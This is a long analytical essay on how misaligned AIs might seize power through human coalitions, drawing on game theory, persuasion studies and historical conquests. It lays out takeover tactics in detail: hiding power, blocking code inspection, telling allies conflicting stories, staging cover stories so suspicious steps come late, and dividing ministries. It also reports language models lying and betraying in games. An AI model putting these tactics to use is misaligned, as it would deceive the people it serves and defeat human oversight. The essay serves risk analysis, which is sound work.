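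The essay's simpler argument is about how often the parties talk. Suppose two rival industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land, and the tribe offers to help one against the other. Between the tribe's occasional meetings with its chosen partner, the two nations meet many times. They work out what the tribe is doing, make each other better offers and divide the land. They hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they can negotiate with each other much faster. AIs could have the same advantage over people.

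Unlike FairBot, current AI systems are huge neural networks. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AIs might bind themselves, it is plausible that advanced systems will be as opaque to each other as human brains are. People might even be better than AIs at judging each other's honesty, because they share an evolutionary history and adapted to living together, while different developers may train AIs in very different ways. An AI could also secretly arrange something in the outside world and then rewrite itself to be easy to read. Inspecting its code wouldn't reveal the arrangement.

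The survey considers two alternatives to reading code. AIs could jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to judge whether each of them was sincere, though running it might use more resources than their deals were worth. They could also rely on intermediaries. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can make agreements through B. The survey suggests that early AI systems might be poor at making commitments and later ones might redesign themselves to be better at it.

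If that is right, the first misaligned AIs would have trouble making binding promises to each other as well as to people. How much time this gives people depends on how similar the AIs are. Abram Demski pointed out in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that even thousands of AI companies would all use similar methods and data. Goldstein recommends building AIs with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together.

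A commenter on the essay challenges its assumption that all the AIs would be misaligned. Partly aligned AIs might naturally group around human interests, and the rest would ally out of necessity, like the Axis powers, who would probably have fought each other if they had won the Second World War. This split would help people only if the partly aligned side were strong enough to win.

In another of Thompson's models, people can move their work from one powerful AI to a rival that takes less, so each AI has a reason to take less. People would also lose this protection if the AIs allied and agreed not to compete.

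### Ways round the problem

Allied AIs would still need people for physical work until they had enough robots, so they would have to convince their human allies that they would keep their promises. Several commitment devices could help, but most weaken just when the AIs are about to win.

If an AI pays an ally in advance, the ally doesn't have to trust it to pay later. The AI then bears the risk, because the ally may keep the money and go to the police. In Thompson's model of payment in advance, which is based on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa, people produce only enough to live on, so the AI has little to steal and does better by paying for future goods. If they fail to deliver, it takes what little they have. But the AI in this model is far stronger than its debtors, and an AI still plotting in secret can't openly collect a debt.

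An ally paid in advance can also count on enjoying the payment only until the takeover, since the AI could confiscate whatever is left afterwards. That may be enough for an elderly official who wants five good years, but it wouldn't satisfy one who worries about grandchildren. Paying in instalments limits what each side can lose at any one time, but somebody eventually has to take the step that makes the AI unstoppable, and that person would want full payment first.

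**Escrow.** If no bank or court stayed independent after a takeover, a machine might hold the ally's reward instead. The survey of commitment devices suggests that a simple automatic mechanism can be easier to trust than a complicated mind. For example, an AI could lock cryptocurrency in a program that releases it to the ally on a fixed date. The ally might well receive the coins, but an AI that ran the economy would decide what they could buy.

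An AI that hired thousands of people for errands could build a reputation for paying reliably. But a minister it wanted to recruit could infer little from that about how the AI would behave after a takeover, when it would no longer need anyone's good opinion. The AI would also struggle to build a reputation for rewarding fellow plotters, because it would have to keep earlier plots secret.

A bad reputation may not put allies off, however, because ambition or hatred of a rival can make people knowingly take a bad risk. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's army in the eighteenth century. The British East India Company backed him to become the province's ruler, but soon it effectively ruled Bengal itself. In 1760 it replaced him with his son-in-law, who accepted even though he had just seen how the Company treated an ally. Cortés's allies also helped a conqueror who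 later betrayed them.

If allies could inspect an AI's code well enough to confirm that it meant to reward them, they would have strong grounds for trusting it. But the company running the AI could use the same method and would find the plot. An AI planning a takeover therefore has good reason to prevent inspection, even though this makes its promises less believable. It could offer its allies a private inspection tool, but they would have to trust the tool.

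**Giving up power.** Fearon notes that a rising country may gain by limiting its own new strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack. For this reason, European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI could similarly give an ally a working off switch, which would make its promise believable for as long as the switch worked. But the ally would then be in charge, which is one way the strategy can fail. The AI might avoid this by accepting the switch now and planning to disable it later, but the ally would have to consider that possibility.

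**Desperate or short-sighted allies.** An AI could also look for people who would accept bad promises. Suppose the weavers expect only 0.2 per period without the ruler, instead of 0.5, because an enemy army is about to overrun them. With a β of 0.6 and no aid, they would have refused even a certain bribe when they expected 0.5. Now they accept if they think the chance of payment is at least 30%. If they expected no more than the 0.125 they get under the ruler, they would accept any chance of payment.

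Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI company that knows a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone. The company's own AI offers to prevent this in return for its freedom. They answer that having no alternative doesn't make an AI's promise any more reliable. That is true, but a company that was certain of disaster might sensibly take even a 5% chance that the AI would keep its promise. The danger is that the company would be wrong about having no alternative, perhaps because the AI had exaggerated how close the competitor was. Governments losing a war and dictators facing a revolt could be tempted in the same way.

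Allies can be short-sighted without being desperate. A reward in advance suits leaders who care mostly about the next few years, even if the people they lead are more patient.

The commitment problem deters only potential allies who recognize it. An official who regards an AI as office software won't ask whether it will keep its word in ten years. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and AI capabilities are hard to measure even for people who worry about them. In the calculation with F = 1 and a β of 0.6, an official who should put the chance that the AI will keep its promise at 10%, but never thinks about it, acts as if the chance were 100% and accepts the offer. An AI might therefore gain more by appearing to have no ambitions than by finding a way to make its promises credible.

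## Coalitions whose members have been deceived

A potential ally can turn an AI down without judging its honesty, simply by asking who will be left once the common enemy is gone and which of them will be strongest. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, built a theory of alliances on this question. They had in mind regimes such as Stalin's, where members of the ruling group repeatedly purged one another and no law protected the losers. Their theory assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, but an AI looking for allies would have good reason to hide this from them.

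### Allies who can see who would be next

In the theory, each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can permanently remove the others. Nobody can make a binding promise not to remove more members later. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup within it could remove the rest and be self-enforcing on its own. This definition is applied to the smallest groups first, then to larger ones. A single member is always self-enforcing, and a pair is self-enforcing only if both are equally strong, because otherwise the stronger removes the weaker.

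Suppose the defence ministry has a power of 3, the interior ministry 4 and an AI 5. The AI and the defence ministry could remove the interior ministry, since their combined power of 8 exceeds its 4. But the AI could then remove the defence ministry, so the defence ministry refuses. The interior ministry refuses to join the AI for the same reason. The two ministries could also remove the AI, but the interior ministry could then remove the defence ministry, so the defence ministry refuses that too, and all three remain.

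Being the strongest party can be dangerous for an AI. If three ministries with powers of 3, 4 and 5 face an AI with a power of 10, their combined power of 12 is enough to remove it. They can do so without worrying about what follows, because their own coalition is self-enforcing. An AI with a power of 13 would be stronger than all three together and would need no coalition. An AI that is strong but not yet dominant therefore has reason to look weaker than it is.

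The theory doesn't model growth in power, so it is less reassuring about an AI whose power is growing. If the AI with a power of 5 doubled its power every six months, it would overtake the two ministries' combined 7 in about three months. The defence ministry might see this coming and still do nothing, because if it helped to remove the AI, it would be left alone with the interior ministry.

Real ministries are rarely so ruthless. If courts and a parliament would stop the interior ministry from abolishing the defence ministry, the two ministries can act against the AI without fearing each other. So the stalemate is a bigger danger in a dictatorship, where ministers have good reason to fear their colleagues.

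### How a lie changes the sum

Suppose the AI hides most of its power and appears to have 2 instead of 5. The defence ministry now expects that together they would beat the interior ministry by 5 to 4, and that it would then be stronger than the AI by 3 to 2. It joins the AI and afterwards discovers that the AI has 5.

A careful minister might have noticed that a partner with a power of 2 should have refused to take part, because it would have been next. But nobody expects office software to worry about its own survival, so its eagerness to help wouldn't look suspicious.

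As well as lying about its strength, an AI could lie to its allies about whom they serve, what the aim is, what will happen to them afterwards, and what it has told other allies. Some of these lies are much easier to catch than others.

An official who thinks the instructions come from a colleague can check by walking down the corridor to ask, or by calling a number that the AI didn't supply. A distant contact is harder to check, but the AI has to invent a new excuse each time the official asks to meet.

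If an AI lies to coalition members about the aim of their work, the work itself tends to reveal the lie. For example, officials who believe that a contract will make the power grid safer may wonder why it removes the manual controls. The AI could delay this by choosing a cover story that requires the same steps as the real plan for as long as possible. The steps that don't fit the story would then come at the end, when members would have less time to react.

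A misaligned AI can most safely lie to its allies about what will happen to them afterwards, because no present fact contradicts the lie. The allies can only reason about what the AI would gain by keeping its word, or look at how it treated earlier helpers. If it abandoned one ally in full view of the others, they would have good reason to expect the same treatment.

### Comparing notes

Lies about what other allies know come out when the allies talk. Among n allies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who could compare notes, which is 10 pairs for five allies and 190 for 20. If all of them have heard the same story, comparing it reveals nothing. If the AI sorts them into k equal groups and tells each group something different, the number of pairs with conflicting stories is

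(n²/2) × (1 − 1/k).

The table applies this to 20 allies. Its last column assumes that each pair with conflicting stories has a 1% chance of comparing them before the plan is complete, whatever the other pairs do.

| Number of stories | Pairs with conflicting stories | Chance that no such pair compares them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 37% |
| 4 | 150 | 22% |
| 20 | 190 | 15% |

An AI that deceives its allies takes on most of the risk when it tells a second version of its story. After that, telling each ally exactly what that ally wants to hear adds comparatively little risk.

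An AI could avoid the problem by recruiting people who don't know each other. If its 20 allies formed five separate cells of four, only 30 pairs would meet, and the AI could tell everyone in a cell the same story so that they found no contradictions. This works for a plot made up of separate errands, but much less well for divide and rule, which targets groups that already deal with each other and usually involves telling them conflicting stories. For example, the AI might tell the defence ministry that the interior ministry wants to take over its budget, and tell the interior ministry the opposite, but both ministers attend the same cabinet meetings, where they could compare what they heard.

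Comparing notes doesn't always expose the AI's lies, though. If the AI has warned the defence minister that the interior minister will deny everything, a denial is just what the defence minister expects to hear. Documents are more useful, because two ministers with different versions of the same memo can see that something is wrong without trusting each other.

### What AI persuasion has achieved

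People talking to an AI on their own are poor at noticing its lies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

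The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI, its lead was still 4.1 points.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's persuasive advantage over the coached debaters. The AI wrote nearly 300 words at a time in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no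 correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied.

The AI also persuaded people to give money. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

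Covert persuasion has been much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

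An AI that worked for a ministry might not have that difficulty, since officials would consult it about the decisions it wanted to influence. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested something like this with 50 professional analysts, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. The analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four technical choices, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which option their agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Those who began with the opposite view changed their minds in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 52% regarded the final recommendation as mostly their own.

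The agents had less influence on the most important decision, whether to expand the programme. 54% of analysts supported expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. By then the analysts could compare results with a fixed threshold, although the agents had helped to shape those results. The agents also had instructions not to distort the data and to give way if the evidence went against them, which would not constrain a misaligned AI. The experiment suggests that an AI could steer much of an ally's work without the ally noticing, particularly where neither option looks wrong.

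### From a changed opinion to a reliable ally

A study participant who moves from 40 to 53 on an attitude scale gives up nothing and can move back the next day, but an ally in a plot has to do something risky, often more than once, while colleagues and family argue against it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their actions. Their own fundraising result shows that AI can change behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than risking prison.

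An ally would also hear from the other side, unlike participants in most of these experiments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people whom a model had misled trusted AI more afterwards than those it had argued out of the theory. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief. The misled participants also did little to spread their new belief in mock social media posts.

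A correction works only if it reaches people and they believe it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a milder remedy, a warning about the source, on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economic policy. Before ChatGPT tried to correct them, some read a short message saying that it was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, partly because people who read it argued back more. So a rival who warned a minister against an AI could expect some success, though most of the effect in the study remained.

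Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world, even though any political campaign or intelligence agency could use it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that scores highly in a 14-minute chat can control people. It is weaker evidence about a small plot, because winning over three officials would not show up in polls or elections, as mass persuasion should.

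Some allies may also stay because leaving is dangerous. A minister who has already signed an illegal order can't leave without admitting to it, and may prefer to go on believing the story that justified it. This would keep the minister obedient for a while, but also alert to any sign that the story was false.

### Alliances between language models

Nobody has tested whether an AI can hold a coalition of deceived humans together through real danger. The closest substitutes are games in which language models form and break alliances.

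In Diplomacy, seven players representing European powers negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time, so nobody has to keep a promise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the game. The models made promises and betrayed allies without being specially trained to play. Other players' goodwill towards a model usually fell as its army grew, as we would expect from the theory of self-enforcing coalitions. OpenAI's o3 was an exception and stayed on good terms with its neighbours while it built a large army.

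Duffy and colleagues also set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. But each trial covered only one round of negotiation, and the same small model, Mistral-Small, played all six other powers. The result shows that lying can start an alliance with a rather gullible partner, but the experiment didn't test whether lying can keep one going.

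*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine leading models broke public promises in about 57% of one-round scenarios. Repeated play gives a better idea of what happens after a lie comes out. A follow-up by the same team, *When Agents Lie* (2026), put models in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted, and everyone saw the results. Depending on the game, models broke their word between 0% and 98.6% of the time.

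In one of the games, diners share a restaurant bill. Each is tempted to order an expensive meal, but everyone does better if they all order cheap ones. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, but after seeing the results it broke 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout. Its copies gave each other close to the lowest possible trust score and earned 2 points each per round, when they could have earned 3.

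Exposing dishonesty did not always protect honest players. In groups that mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as mere talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, although every player could see what the others had done.

In So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, four players need each other's help but only one can win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports 146 games between language models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the shortest games and 70% of the longest. Its most common trick was to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", then announce that the bank had closed. Gemini did not try this when all four players were copies of it.

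The game then opened to the public, and each human player faced three AIs. People won 88.4% of the 605 completed games, while Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%. People won mainly by dividing the AIs, or letting them divide themselves, rather than by seeing through their lies. When an AI captured a pile of chips, it used them against another AI 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen randomly among its three opponents. The human could therefore wait while the AIs weakened each other.

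That result is encouraging but limited. Only about one session in ten ended in a completed game, although very few people quit after the AIs had eliminated them. Much stronger models than those tested were available by late 2026. The players also knew they were in a game of betrayal, whereas an official using an AI to draft letters has no such warning and isn't watching for betrayal.

### A lie with a deadline

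The main reply to these arguments is that a deceived coalition, like a secret plot, has to last only until the AI no longer needs it.

Some historical deceptions lasted far longer than a fast-growing AI might need. In 1921 the Soviet secret police created a false monarchist underground, the Trust, to deceive Russian exiles and foreign intelligence services. Its representatives told the exiles that the monarchists inside Russia were strong but needed time, and that terrorist attacks would spoil their preparations. Exiles who believed this held back, and some crossed the border to help. One of them, the writer Vasily Shulgin, secretly toured the country in the winter of 1925–26 with the Trust as his guide, and published an admiring book about the trip. Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, crossed in 1925 and never came back. The operation collapsed in 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of the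 men running it, fled to Finland and exposed it.

The Trust deceived suspicious exiles for about six years, even though their lives depended on discovering the deception. An AI that played every member itself would not risk a member defecting and exposing it, as Opperput exposed the Trust. But the secret police also controlled the country where the exiles would have had to check the story. They could open the border for a visitor, stage a meeting and arrest anyone who asked the wrong questions. An AI that controlled only its allies' screens could be exposed if they checked its claims in person.

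How much the reply helps an AI depends on how long its plot takes. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found faded over five to ten months, which matters little if the plot takes three weeks, and an AI in daily contact with an ally could repeat its arguments whenever they began to wear off. If the plot takes several years, allies have more time to compare what the AI has told them, and they see more events that its story didn't lead them to expect.

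The deadline for discovering the lie can also come well before the AI is dominant. In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, if the defence ministry discovers the truth while the interior ministry still exists, the two have 7 against the AI's 5 and can stop it, provided they trust each other enough to try. Once the interior ministry is gone, the defence ministry has only 3 against 5. The AI therefore has to maintain the lie only until the interior ministry falls, even if the AI is still far weaker than the original government. If a law let a court restore an abolished ministry with its staff and budget intact, the AI would have to deceive the defence ministry for longer.

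## Armed force in past seizures of power

An AI that has turned two ministries against each other still has to remove the losing minister. If the minister refuses to leave and the staff keep working, someone has to force the minister out. People who took power by dividing their opponents usually had soldiers for this. Caesar had his legions, and Mobutu and Trujillo both rose through armies before they had many favours to hand out. Although their careers are good evidence that divide and rule works for someone with troops, they give little reason to think it would work for someone without them.

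### Cortés's own men and everyone else's

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, drew a more worrying lesson from the sixteenth-century European conquests. He argued that a small group can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, even if its members are fighting among themselves. An AI might therefore not need vastly superior weapons. It could advise one human faction in a war against the others and become the real ruler, using the people who obeyed it to put down those who didn't.

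Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him for some months. Cortés was acting without permission, and in 1520 a force twice the size of his own arrived from Cuba to arrest him. He defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 to besiege the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors.

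Historians broadly confirm these proportions. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the historian Matthew Restall puts the Spanish share of the attackers at less than 1%. With about 1,000 Spaniards, that implies more than 100,000 attackers, which rules out only the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and most of these Nahuas had been Aztec subjects.

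Kokotajlo wrongly describes Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, as a city that was thinking about rebelling, and he places the alliance after the retreat of 1520. According to the archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), Tlaxcala had kept out of the Aztec empire for decades, and its warriors fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before deciding to join them. So the division Cortés exploited already existed. Tlaxcala was hostile to the empire and had a large army, and its leaders knew how well his men could fight because they had fought them.

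Cortés's allies were unreliable when the war went badly. In late June 1521, the defenders of Tenochtitlan killed over a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68 more, roughly a tenth of the company. They executed the captives on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of allies went home. The allies came back in July, when the defenders were retreating. This fits Myerson's model, in which captains fight only for a leader who is likely enough to win.

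Cortés could survive a month like that because he had soldiers who couldn't go home. The blog post *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces a passage from *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* in which Restall writes that steel weapons repeatedly let the Spaniards hold out long enough for their allies to rescue them. An AI might survive the loss of its allies by keeping copies of itself on computers that nobody knew about, but hidden copies could not hold a city or a ministry until the allies came back.

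The conquest supports both sides of the argument. Local allies supplied more than 99% of the besieging army, so an outsider can get most of its force from other people. But the Spaniards also brought their own force, and without it they would probably have died before the alliance could win.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards afterwards broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. But Carballo adds that Tlaxcala, one of those allies, argued for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" during the rest of the century, and that its soldiers helped Spain to conquer land from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The Spaniards went on fighting in and around the former empire for another 26 years, and Restall notes that Mesoamericans still outnumbered Spaniards on the Spanish side. The Spaniards therefore had good reason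 to treat the allies they still needed better than the others.

The Tlaxcaltecs had also misjudged the kind of rule they were helping to establish. In Mesoamerica, the winner of a war usually taxed the loser and left local politics and religion alone. Spain was building an empire that controlled both directly. A minister who expected an AI takeover to be much like a change of government could make the same mistake, even after judging the AI's strength correctly.

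### Steel, horses and smallpox

Restall thinks that disease, local disunity and Spanish steel largely explain the conquest, and that Cortés would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Guns mattered much less, because they were scarce and the humidity often made the powder too wet to fire. The sword was the most important weapon, since a Spaniard could fight with one for hours and take only light wounds.

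Others rank the weapons differently. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that Restall underestimates mounted lancers, which it compares to tanks. After reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests, Kokotajlo put horses first, followed by armour, steel weapons and guns, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He added that the small warships Cortés had built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been necessary for victory. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Townsend wants historians to put technology at the centre but to define it much more broadly, to include ships, navigation and printing. She rejects the legend that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, and argues that the Aztecs saw the technological gap at once and responded to it intelligently.

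In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that the new tactics and gunpowder technology of European warfare played no significant part in expansion overseas before the Industrial Revolution. In his account, Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to states too strong to fight. This gives allies even more importance than Kokotajlo does. But Sharman's claim is about military innovations, so it does not rule out an advantage from steel swords, which were already old weapons in 1519 but which the Aztecs did not have.

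Disease is the most disputed cause. Smallpox reached the mainland in the spring of 1520 with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, much like those in Europe at the time. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reviewed Brooks's sources and many others in both languages, and concluded that Brooks had misread his sources. McCaa thinks the exact death rate can't be determined but puts it well above the European level and below one half. A conquistador who testified in the 1540s thought that more than a quarter of the population had died and that this had shortened the war.

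The deaths of rulers may have helped Cortés more than the total number of deaths did. Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, died of smallpox after reigning for 80 days. New Aztec rulers normally raided their subject towns to secure their obedience, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no chance to do this, and Cortés won over many of the towns one by one. Cortés also told the Spanish emperor that so many chieftains were dying that people had asked him to appoint their successors. Cortés was therefore filling offices, as an incumbent does, before he had won the war.

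Kokotajlo at first accepted that disease weakened his argument, but said his conclusion held at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this concession after reading three histories. His reasons in *predictions questions about conquistadors* are that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Cortés had controlled Mexico through Moctezuma for months before the disease arrived. He puts Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%.

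The first reason is weaker than it looks. Smallpox killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcaltec ruler who had persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés, but by then their loyalty was secure. The Aztec empire depended on many unwilling subjects, so it had more to lose from its ruler's sudden death than an alliance that wanted to bring it down. The months when Cortés ruled through Moctezuma are better evidence, although they ended in a revolt that nearly destroyed the Spaniards. Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards provoked the revolt by massacring nobles at a festival while Cortés was away.

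Even if the first version of his caveat was right, it is only somewhat reassuring, because wars, epidemics and contested successions are common enough that an AI could wait for one. It might also try to start one if it were unwilling to wait.

### Two more conquests and many failures

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He got close to the emperor, Atahualpa, by promising that he came in peace, then killed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. For months the Inca obeyed orders that Pizarro gave through Atahualpa. Pizarro eventually murdered him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital. According to *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Inca knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

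The Spaniards then ruled through puppets, one of whom, Manco Inca, turned against them. He escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital and his followers drifted away. As in Mexico, the conquerors survived a defection because they had soldiers where they needed them. An AI whose puppet president turned against it would need some substitute for those soldiers.

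Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, is his best answer to critics who emphasize the role of disease. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. He had no help from plague or civil war, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Local allies were again crucial. But Afonso only seized ports, which is much easier than ruling the empires behind them, and he had a navy and a king who sent reinforcements. A commenter on Kokotajlo's follow-up also argued that the Portuguese remained a minor power in India and achieved little in China or Japan.

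These three men are a poor guide to a conquistador's chances. Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and mentions Montejo's early attempts to conquer Yucatan. Kokotajlo denies that there were many failures for each success, because the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell. Both can be right, since Restall is counting expeditions and Kokotajlo is counting empires. The failure rate of expeditions matters to an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover, but the fall of both empires matters more to people who expect many AIs to try, because one success would be enough.

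The same commenter thought that the Maya of Yucatan resisted for longer because they were already fragmented, which counts against the idea that division always helps a conqueror. Pizarro could paralyse the Inca by capturing their emperor, but the Maya had no single ruler. In this respect, a world of nearly 200 governments looks more like the Maya than the Inca, unless most of them come to depend on the same AI system.

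### Hired armies and the people who owned them

The Mamluks of Egypt were already an army when they seized power. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, mostly Turks, converted them to Islam and trained them for years as elite soldiers. The rulers expected a slave with no family nearby to be more loyal than a tribal ally. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand of these slaves and housed them together on an island in the Nile.

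The Mamluks served al-Salih well, and in 1250 they defeated a French crusade and helped to capture its king. But al-Salih had died during the campaign. His son Turanshah threatened to get rid of the senior Mamluks, and they killed him that May. They first put al-Salih's widow on the throne, then made one of their own commanders ruler and gave a child from the old dynasty the title of sultan. Mamluks went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years.

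The Mamluks' masters had rules that made it hard for any one Mamluk to found a dynasty. His sons were born free and so couldn't normally join the corps, and his land went back to the state when he died. But these rules did nothing to stop the Mamluks from acting together. Developers who limit what each copy of an AI can remember or own would have the same problem if the copies shared a goal.

The Mamluks are a useful precedent for an army of obedient machines. But the Mamluks who killed Turanshah were the best soldiers in the country, so we can learn very little from them about an AI that has to win by talking.

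The British East India Company began as a trading firm with a few forts. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men against an army of roughly 50,000. Much of that army stood aside because Clive had secretly promised the throne of Bengal to one of its commanders, Mir Jafar. Few successes of divide and rule are clearer, and this one might encourage a plotter who has no troops.

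But the Company still needed its soldiers. Mir Qasim, the son-in-law who replaced Mir Jafar, turned against it within a few years and found powerful allies. The Company beat them at Buxar in 1764, and a year later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It used this money to expand its army, which had well over 100,000 men by the early nineteenth century. Most of them were Indian, so the Company still relied on intermediaries. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied. The British government put down the rebellion and took India away from the Company the following year.

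An AI could copy the early stages of this. It might persuade one faction to stand aside, pay for guards with what it gained, and then use them against that faction. The first step would still be harder for an AI than it was for Clive, because Mir Jafar could see that the man he was betting on had 3,000 soldiers.

### Winning power with few troops

Some people have taken power without an army of their own, and these cases are the best evidence against the objection. In October 1922 Benito Mussolini sent perhaps 30,000 badly armed Fascists towards Rome while he stayed in Milan. The Italian army could almost certainly have stopped them. The prime minister drew up a decree of martial law, but the king refused to sign it and asked Mussolini to form a government. Mussolini therefore gained office by bluffing one man, and the bluff was credible partly because his followers had spent two years beating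 and killing their opponents.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligence, mentions the Bolsheviks. In October 1917 this small, disciplined party took over Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations while its rivals failed to organise a response. The Bolsheviks had armed workers, sailors and part of the city's garrison on their side, and most of the other soldiers stayed neutral. They took the city with little fighting, but had to build an army of millions and win a civil war to keep the country.

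Ruhollah Khomeini came closer to taking power without soldiers. He returned to Iran from exile in February 1979 with enormous crowds supporting him but no army. Ten days later, after some airmen had mutinied and guerrillas had joined the fighting, the army's commanders declared it neutral and the old government fell. Over the next few years, Khomeini pushed out the liberals and left-wingers who had worked with him and expected to share power. By then he had founded his own armed force, the Revolutionary Guards. He had started with millions of followers who knew who he was and wanted him to rule, an advantage that an AI hiding its aims could not have.

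Joseph Stalin's rise is harder to attribute to armed force, because his rival Leon Trotsky ran the Red Army. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party. Many of his colleagues regarded the post as clerical, but it gave him control over appointments and access to the party's files. He joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin. By 1929 he had defeated all four, and he later had them killed.

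An AI that handled a government's personnel records and correspondence might have some of Stalin's advantages. But the Bolsheviks had already overthrown the state by force, so Stalin did not have to, and the police and army took orders from the party whose officials he was choosing. Trotsky could have tried to use the army against him, but chose to accept the party's decisions. Stalin's colleagues could have dismissed an AI in his position much more easily, unless they believed its decisions came from one of them.

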